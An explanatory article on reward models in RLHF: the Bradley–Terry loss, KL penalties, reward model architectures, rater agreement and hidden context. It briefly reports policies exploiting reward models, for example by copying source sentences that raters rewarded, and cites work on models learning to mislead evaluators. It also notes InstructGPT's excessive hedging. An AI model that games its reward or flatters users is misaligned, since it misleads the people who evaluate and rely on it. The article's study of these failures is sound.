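# Reward models trained on human feedback: what they predict, how well calibrated they are, and how they relate to the policy they train

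## How human judgements become a training signal

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which outputs of an AI system people will prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Developers build reward models to train a second network, today usually a language model, towards qualities that people recognise easily but can rarely write down as a formula, such as the helpfulness of a reply or the faithfulness of a summary. The second network produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the second network to raise its scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

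### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Someone asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The rater, the person whose judgement the dataset stores, picks the second answer.

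Here the two answers came from different models. In a training run, both often come from the model being trained, which developers sample two or more times on the same prompt. Either way, the judgement is recorded as a triple of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, without the rater's reasons. In this example, accuracy, caution and length all favour the same answer, so only the pattern across thousands of other triples can separate their effects.

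Training the reward model on these triples is ordinary supervised learning. The network scores both answers, and each update raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other. A formula called the Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that a rater would choose the first answer.

Once trained, the reward model can score new answers without human raters. The language model samples some answers to a new prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Before any of this, developers usually fine-tune the language model on answers written by people, so that reinforcement learning starts from a model that already attempts the task. They often also repeat the loop, collecting new comparisons on the improved model's answers, though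 the repetition may be slight. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of their comparisons from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

### Policy, reward and reference policy

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model under training, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible *action* in each situation. In an Atari game, the situation is the screen and an action is a move of the joystick. For a language model, the situation is the prompt $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$. The action can be the whole answer or each token (a word or piece of a word), and the choice is mostly a matter of convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human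 feedback*, counted every token as a step but gave a reward only for the finished summary. Ouyang and colleagues treated one prompt, one answer and one score as a complete episode.

The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, averaged over prompts and sampled answers. In a game, the reward is the points scored. In RLHF, the reward model computes it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers train the reward model themselves.

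The usual way to raise the reward is a *policy gradient* method, which follows this expression:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $r$ is the reward, and $b$ is a baseline, typically an estimate of the average reward on that prompt. Suppose four sampled answers score 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 1, so the update pushes the first answer's probability up and the last two down, while the second contributes nothing because its score equals the baseline. An answer the policy never samples also contributes nothing, however well it would have scored. If all four had scored 1, there would have been no signal. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy gradient method in OpenAI's early RLHF work on language, adds a limit on how far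 a single update can move the policy.

With nothing to hold it back, this process follows the reward model wherever the scores lead, including into answers that score well and that people dislike. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and penalise the trained policy for moving away from it. They measure the movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

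$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made an answer, averaged over the answers the trained policy now gives. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two answers and training shifts the split to 90–10, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If training moves all the probability onto one answer, the divergence is 0.69 nats.

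Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the penalty into the reward itself:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the policy is penalised for drifting from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty mainly to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still accurate, and also to preserve some variety in the answers. In their experiments on writing style, where raters judged style alone, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

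A reward model can also improve answers without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n* sampling, the system draws $n$ answers to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but multiplies the computation needed for each reply.

### The network that gives the score

In its usual build, a reward model is a language model with a different last layer. As a language model reads a text it computes, at each token, a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which represents the text up to that point. An output layer then converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers remove the output layer and attach a linear head in its place. The head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products. At the last token, once the network has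 processed the prompt and the whole answer, the sum is the score:

$$r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the hidden state and $\eta$ holds the weights of the head. In the version of Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, $\phi$ has 4,096 entries, so the new head is tiny beside the network under it. Training normally adjusts the whole network, head and body together.

The reward model and the policy often start from related language models. Ziegler and colleagues started both from the same pretrained model, since scoring text also requires an understanding of language. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues started their reward models from models already fine-tuned on human-written answers. The reward model and the policy can differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters with reward models of 6 billion, partly to save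 computation and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

### Why a model stands in for people

Having people supply every reward directly is impractical because reinforcement learning needs so many. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and asked people about less than 1% of what their agents did. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million episodes of reinforcement learning, each of which needed a reward, using between 5,000 and 60,000 human labels, or about 33 to 400 rewards per label. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

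Once a model does most of the judging, human labour is no longer the overwhelming cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for one Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. But written dialogue costs more to judge than a video clip. At Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, worried that small datasets would limit reward models, so they first trained theirs on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and reverted Wikipedia vandalism. After this training, the models learned more from each human comparison.

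### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Before 2017, work on learning from human preferences dealt mostly with small problems. That year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to deep neural networks. Their raters watched pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. On simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 such choices worked nearly as well as training on the task's true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 choices, the agents equalled or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert they never got past the first level. The most telling demonstration was of backflips. Although nobody had a formula for a good backflip, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do them from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

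Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language using GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter model. Raters saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. For the style tasks, 5,000 such choices were enough to train a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarisation went less well. With 60,000 labels, the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters liked the result, perhaps because they judged accuracy quickly by checking for copied text, which the policy had in effect learned to supply.

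Stiennon and colleagues treated this as a data quality problem. They wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and tracked agreement, until raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time). They then used 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts to train a policy with 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, which accounted for part of the gain, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

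InstructGPT extended the recipe from one task to whatever users of OpenAI's programming interface asked for. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The reward models learned from 33,000 prompts. People then preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. RLHF later became a standard stage in training chatbots.

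### Reward models beside checkers and judges in 2026

Training for mathematics and code has since largely switched to automatic checks. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, so nobody has to predict a rater's opinion. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) attributes the switch to policies learning to exploit scalar reward models, and to these models doing little to improve performance on hard reasoning problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book for practitioners, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible and reserves learned reward models for tasks that mostly can't be checked, above all open-ended helpfulness. Even in mathematics, fixed rules handle some correct answers poorly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a correct proof can take many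 forms and the same answer can be written in many notations.

According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), learned rewards remain the norm outside such domains, and developers' reports support this. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open language model, describes rule-based checkers for code, logic and instruction-following, and a reward model trained on preference pairs for tasks with no checkable answer. The reward model compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer, and the reward is its confidence that the new answer is better. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same division for a model that also handles images. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with learned judges, because rules are precise but narrow, while learned judges cover more tasks but give more variable scores.

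The form of the learned part has changed. The reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* is a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons in words before it gives its judgement. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also uses one, which reads a conversation and two candidate answers, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores both for helpfulness and ranks them. This reward model still depends on human comparisons, because Nvidia trained it largely on public datasets of people's preferences.

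Generative reward models, which write out a judgement before scoring, are popular, but the evidence that they outperform scalar models is mixed. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which they generalise better, while Lambert's textbook reports that they trail scalar models on reward model benchmarks. Model size may explain much of this difference. In the experiments of *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models were ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, whereas generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Writing before scoring also makes generative models slow. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, calls generative reward computation a primary bottleneck.

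A third source of reward needs no preference data of its own. Developers write a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, and prompt a language model to judge an answer against each one. A formula then combines the verdicts into a number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond domains where answers can be checked, but one that depends strongly on the judge's quality. The *Step 3.5 Flash* team ran into this problem when they used a rubric judge for research reports. The judge's middle verdict, "partially satisfied", often conflicted with experts' preferences, so the team converted the three verdicts into a reward with only two values.

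Plain scalar reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) trains one on people's comparisons of plans for undoing damage that a computer-operating agent had caused. The reward model then picks the best of several plans that a language model proposes, which is best-of-n selection applied to plans. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf reward model in place of human raters. The policy produces eight answers to a prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones become the preferred and rejected answers in a new set of training comparisons.

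## From comparisons to scores

A rater picks the better of two answers without scoring either one, so turning these choices into scores requires an assumption about how an answer's quality affects the rater's choice. Nearly all scalar reward models use the assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

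Give every answer a positive strength $p$. The Bradley–Terry model says that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$, so an answer with three times the strength of its rival wins three times out of four. Writing each strength as $p=e^{r}$ gives a score $r$ that can take any value:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

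Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two answers score 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the predicted probability that the first is preferred is $\sigma(1.5)$, about 0.82, or odds of about 4.5 to 1. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the gap nor the probability, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only relative to another answer's score.

Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The probability of one recorded choice is $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into something to minimise:

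$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

With the linear head from the previous section, $r=\eta^{\top}\phi$, the gap equals $\eta^{\top}[\phi(x,y_c)-\phi(x,y_r)]$. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the model is then an ordinary logistic regression whose input is the difference between the two feature vectors.

With the earlier scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the loss is 0.20 if the rater chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.70 if the rater chose the other one. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability the reward model gave to the choice the rater did not make, so it is 0.18 after the correct prediction and 0.82 after the wrong one.

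If 100 raters judged this pair and 82 chose the first answer, the loss would be smallest at a gap of about 1.5. Real datasets almost never repeat a pair that many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with public leaderboards that rank chatbots by the same formula. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 chatbots, whereas a reward model's dataset typically compares each answer once, which is far too little data to estimate a separate score for each answer.

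The method still works because the network computes scores from features, so a comparison between two answers also informs the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is smooth enough in those features, the learned score gaps between answers approach the true gaps as comparisons accumulate. On any single pair, though, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows in favour of the preferred answer, and a network can memorise its data by widening every gap. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that developers usually make only one pass over the comparisons to avoid overfitting.

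### What comparisons leave undetermined

Both answers in a comparison normally share a prompt, so the scores for each prompt can be shifted by a different constant without changing the predicted preferences. For example, the preferences would stay the same if every answer about cooking scored 5 points higher and every answer about tax law scored 30 points lower. The network still gives each prompt's answers some overall score level, but that level comes from its initial weights and shared features, not from raters' judgments.

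Score levels can differ a lot between prompts. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia report that their best Bradley–Terry reward model gave scores from −33.50 to 2.65 on the answers in one benchmark. They advise comparing scores only between answers to the same prompt. A constant added to every score for a prompt does no harm in policy gradient training as long as the baseline is an average for that prompt, because subtracting the baseline removes the constant. It does matter if a developer builds a fine-tuning dataset by keeping every answer that scores above some threshold.

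Comparing answers to different prompts would put their scores on a common scale. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons. They show that, under fairly mild assumptions, these pairs differ more in quality on average than pairs from the same prompt, which makes them easier to label correctly. However, raters then have to compare answers to unrelated requests, such as a good recipe and a good proof.

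The same issue arises in a milder form within a dataset, where scores for two answers are comparable only if a chain of comparisons, or shared features, connects the answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measured how well four public datasets covered the differences that mattered on one test set, a property they call connectivity. They trained a linear head on 10,000 pairs from each. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset had large score gaps but poor connectivity to the test set, and the reward model trained on it ranked 74.0% of test pairs correctly. SHP had smaller gaps but much better connectivity, and its model reached 78.4%. A model trained on data from the same source as the test set reached 82.2%.

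The scale of the scores is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on assumptions about the noise in people's choices. A gap of 1.5 means an 82% chance of winning only because the formula fixes the amount and shape of that noise. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula: each answer has a fixed true utility, each rater misjudges each answer by some amount, and the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model. Under the logistic assumption, an answer that wins 82% of the time is 1.5 ahead and one that wins 99% of the time is 4.6 ahead, three times as far. Under the Gaussian assumption, the gaps are 0.92 and 2.3, a ratio of about 2.5.

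Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out in general which reward functions no amount of data can tell apart. They consider an agent that earns reward at every step, and raters who compare its *trajectories*, meaning complete runs. Their results depend on what raters compare and how they err:

- If raters compare complete runs with logistic noise, the data determine the reward function except on steps that no run can reach, and except for *potential shaping*. This moves reward between steps in a way that changes every run's total by the same constant. For a language model, a reward of 1 on the last token and a reward of 0.1 on each of ten tokens give the same total, so comparisons of whole answers cannot separate them.
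- If raters also compare fragments of runs, down to single steps, the shaping ambiguity disappears and only impossible steps remain undetermined.
- If raters never err, the data lose the scale. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number always fits equally well, and in some environments so does any increasing transformation that leaves zero in place.
- If raters who never err compare gambles between runs, the data fix the relative sizes of the gaps, though still not the unit.

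Noisy raters therefore reveal more than perfect ones, because how often they make mistakes indicates how large the gap between two scores is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited repeated comparisons.

Another problem with treating the gap as a measure of importance is that it measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two pairs of answers. In one pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both the same large gap, even though the spelling mistake matters much less.

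Whitfill and Slocum then asked five raters how much they would pay for the better answer, collecting over 25,000 judgements. The amounts clustered more tightly than they would in a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against the Bradley–Terry assumption. This evidence is weak because Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise around the difference in score between the two answers in each pair, and amounts pooled over thousands of pairs also reflect how that difference varies from pair to pair. In a more direct test, a model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices. It had the advantage of being trained on the kind of label it was tested on, but the difference in error should still have been small if choices already showed how strongly raters preferred an answer.

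### Hard cases for the assumption

The Bradley–Terry model requires more than a consistent order. If A beats B at odds of 4.5 to 1 and B beats C at 4.5 to 1, then A must beat C at about 20 to 1, or 95% of the time. If raters prefer A to C only 85% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results, even though they still rank A above B and B above C.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the data violate the Bradley–Terry assumption, training still converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preference probabilities in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset. In their tests on synthetic data with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points when the assumption held, but only to 6.6 points when it did not. They also warn that the assumption is doubtful when the preferred answer is an edited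 version of the rejected one, because the model fits naturally when the two come from independent sources.

A rater's preferences may form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores cannot represent this, because $r_A>r_B>r_C$ rules out $r_C>r_A$. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles to raters judging different pairs by different qualities, such as accuracy in one pair and tone in the next. If each answer in the cycle beats the next one 70% of the time, the closest Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

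One remedy is to replace each answer's score with a vector. The general preference model of *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) computes a number from each pair of vectors, and the number changes sign when the two answers are swapped. In the simplest case, each answer is a point on a circle, and the number is the sine of the angle from one point to the other. Three points spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each answer beats the next by the same margin. However, an answer no longer has a value of its own for a policy to raise. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines the comparisons across several such circles into one training signal, with weights that it adjusts during training to limit exploitation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) instead splits preferences into a part that scores can express and a cyclic remainder.

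The Bradley–Terry model implies that adding a third option never changes the odds between two others, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that methods built on this assumption can reward answers that people don't prefer. According to the paper, the flaw is not pronounced with ordinary pairwise data but becomes serious when developers ask raters other kinds of question.

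However, adding a third answer to pairwise data can reverse the ranking of the first two. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a policy trained with two possible answers almost always gave the one that most raters preferred. When the dataset included a third answer, the policy switched almost entirely to the other original answer. For example, suppose raters choose B over R 60% of the time, R over G 90% of the time and B over G 60% of the time, with 100 comparisons of each pair. R wins 130 comparisons and B wins 120. When every pair occurs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by total wins, so R scores higher than B although most raters prefer B. Without G in the dataset, B scores higher.

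**Ties.** The formula has no outcome for "equally good". Statisticians have long had extensions that do. In Davidson's version, for a score gap $\Delta$,

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}$$

where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. With $\nu=1$ and a gap of 1.5, the better answer wins 59% of the time, loses 13% and ties 28%. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) observes, such models come from contests in which ties are a minority outcome and mean near-equality, which need not hold when people judge text.

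Reward model developers mostly avoid the question of how to model ties. Wang and colleagues gave raters no option to call two answers equal, hoping to make them look harder for differences. After averaging, 22% of the samples still scored zero, and the team dropped them. Under Davidson's formula, this would waste data without distorting the scores, because the odds of winning versus losing remain 4.5 to 1 after the ties are removed. This is not true of other tie models, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) finds that fitting a model without ties to preferences that include them biases the measured strength of preference.

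**Several qualities in one number.** An answer can be more accurate than its rival but harder to read. A single score combines these qualities using weights that no one chose. The weights depend on which pairs were in the dataset and on who judged them (the subject of the next section). Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two heads on one network. They trained one head on comparisons and the other to predict separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. They then used the reward model to train a policy and to select answers on unfamiliar prompts, and scored the results with a larger reward model. The combined network beat a plain Bradley–Terry model. It did about equally well when only the comparison head supplied the score, so the ratings seem to have helped by improving the features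 that both heads share.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues reply to many of these objections by arguing that a developer who uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers only needs the best answer to score highest. Any increasing transformation of the scores would pick the same answer. On this view, the Bradley–Terry model is one convenient way to learn an order, and errors in its probabilities don't matter if the order is right. Because the same argument permits simpler methods, Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, from a single answer, whether it had won its comparison, and used the classifier's raw output as the score. In more than 12,000 training runs, this was a viable alternative to the Bradley–Terry loss.

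The reply works for best-of-$n$ sampling but not for reinforcement learning, which raises the average score, and averages depend on the size of the gaps between scores. If three answers score 3, 1 and 0, a policy that gives the best and the worst answer half the time each averages 1.5, which beats always giving the middle answer. If the middle answer scores 2 instead, the order is the same, but always giving the middle answer is better. Skalse and colleagues likewise conclude that in environments with an element of chance, error-free comparisons alone are not enough to find the best policy.

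A policy free to give the best answer to every prompt would escape the problem. Trained policies are not that free. The KL penalty holds them near the reference policy, with a force that depends on the scale of the scores, and one network has to serve every prompt, so a habit that helps on some prompts spreads to others. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, built an example around this limit. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

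| Strategy | Value on prompt 1 | Value on prompt 2 | Value on prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Suppose the policy cannot tell the three prompts apart and must use one strategy for all of them. C is clearly the best choice. But A beats both rivals on two of the three prompts, and standard RLHF, which here amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, picks A. The comparisons do not record that C loses narrowly and A loses badly.

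Zhao and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this in general, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. For any starting model, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable performance by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They suspect the loss mainly affects robust habits, such as double-checking a calculation, which look like wasted effort on most prompts but prevent disaster on a few. Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar impossibility result for trade-offs between prompts.

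Both theorems are about the worst case. If the policy in the example could recognise the prompts, training on comparisons would lead it to use A on the first two and B on the third, for a total of 3. It is less clear how often the limit affects real training. In one run that trained a policy directly on comparisons, Whitfill and Slocum found that 27 of 100 validation examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training therefore does trade some prompts against others, but this result does not show that it makes the wrong trades.

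### Ratings, distributions and written judgements

The most direct way to find out how much better one answer is than another is to ask people to rate each answer. A regression reward model learns from such ratings, for example from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the rating. Its scores have a fixed meaning, so the same threshold can apply to every prompt. For reasoning tasks, Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from solutions labelled correct or incorrect and output the probability that a solution is right. Process reward models do the same for each step of the reasoning.

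Ratings are coarser than comparisons. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same answers, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters consistently preferred one answer. They used this data to compare reward models trained on ratings with reward models trained on preferences, the first such comparison on matched examples. Both kinds started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Raters had also marked each preference as slight, clear or strong, and a "scaled" Bradley–Terry loss multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. The scores below are accuracies on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 labelled comparisons.

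| Training method | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regression on five separate qualities | 92.4 |
| Bradley–Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| Writing a justification, then choosing | 88.1 |
| Choosing without a justification | 90.0 |

The best regression and Bradley–Terry models score almost the same on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than using all the information raters gave, and the gain from the strength labels supports this. Combining both kinds of data worked best, and extrapolating the final change in weights raised the score to 94.1. But RewardBench only tests whether a model ranks responses correctly, so regression models score no higher for having a meaningful scale.

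Another option is to predict a distribution over ratings. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model assign a probability to each possible rating of an answer. The chance that the chosen answer beats the rejected one is then the chance that its rating comes out higher:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sum_{s}p(s\mid x,y_c)\sum_{s'<s}p(s'\mid x,y_r)$$

Suppose half of all raters would give a joke 5 and the other half would give it 1, while everyone would give a plain answer 3 and a better answer 4. The joke would beat each answer half the time, but the better answer would always beat the plain one. Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce this, because both answers would need the same score as the joke and therefore the same score as each other. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every answer's quality follows a single-peaked curve called a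 Gumbel distribution, with the same shape and width for every answer.

The distributional model with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 on four reward model benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters. The difference can't be attributed entirely to the distribution because the systems were built on different language models, although even a 7-billion-parameter version of the distributional model reached 70.4.

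On the same benchmarks, a generative reward model that writes a critique and then outputs a scalar averaged 68.7, and DeepSeek's, which writes its rating as text, averaged 69.9. Differences on individual benchmarks were larger. DeepSeek's generative model led the Bradley–Terry model by 11 points on RMB and trailed it by 7 on the correctness part of PPE. In the matched comparison by Wang and colleagues, training a model to write human-style justifications led to lower accuracy than training it to output only the choice, though the training set had only about 6,600 examples.

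Generative models that judge two answers at a time also don't give each answer a single score. Their judgments may not form a consistent ranking, and picking the best of many answers takes a series of comparisons, each of which can require generating hundreds of tokens. Scoring an answer with a scalar model takes about as much computation as generating one token.

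## What the score is a prediction of

The Bradley–Terry loss falls when a reward model predicts the choices in its dataset more accurately, and it takes account of nothing else. Developers usually want the score to mean more than that. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for comments on a business plan that has a mistake in its cash-flow forecast. One answer praises the plan and suggests a few improvements. The other explains the mistake. The gap between their scores could be a prediction of any of these:

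- which answer one rater will pick in the few minutes allowed
- which answer the same rater would pick after working through the forecast
- which answer people in general would prefer
- which answer is better, whatever anyone thinks of it

The training data records only labelers' quick choices. A reward model's score therefore predicts people's considered judgment, public opinion or the quality of a response only to the extent that these agree with those choices, and researchers have found several cases where they don't.

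### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. To check whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of particular raters, the team divided its raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on.

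The reward model therefore matched a familiar rater about as often as another rater would have. The highest possible accuracy is somewhere between about 73% and 84%, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them would agree 73% of the time, and a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right 84% of the time. If raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two of them would still agree about 73% of the time, but no model could be right more often than that.

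Agreement also depends on the task. In *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024), people chose which of two texts better served a given outcome. Their agreement was 0.170, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than they agreed with each other, at 0.219. Agreement was higher in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), where experienced programmers judged whether programs were correct and the correlation between evaluators was 0.63. With agreement this limited, the accuracies above 90% that Nvidia reported on RewardBench can't carry over to raters' choices in general. A model can reach such figures only on pairs whose labels leave little room for dispute.

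Hired raters are also an imperfect substitute for users. InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they judged answers to requests that other people had written. They followed OpenAI's instructions, so the score reflects those instructions too. Ouyang and colleagues told the raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. For example, it said there was no way to accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin.

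The researchers told raters labelling training data to put helpfulness first if it conflicted with other aims. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers "really care about". The reward model had therefore learned to predict choices made under a different standard from the one used in the final evaluation.

### Pooled raters and the Borda count

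A reward model's input contains the prompt and the answer but not the person who judged them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the input. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from customers who are mostly well off. One thing it can mention is the Pell Grant, US government aid for students from low-income families. With numbers filled in, the raters' values might look like this:

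| Answer about | Value to high-income raters (80%) | Value to low-income raters (20%) | Average value | Share of comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay writing | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 80% | 0.97 |
| Deadlines | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% | 0 |
| The Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% | −0.97 |

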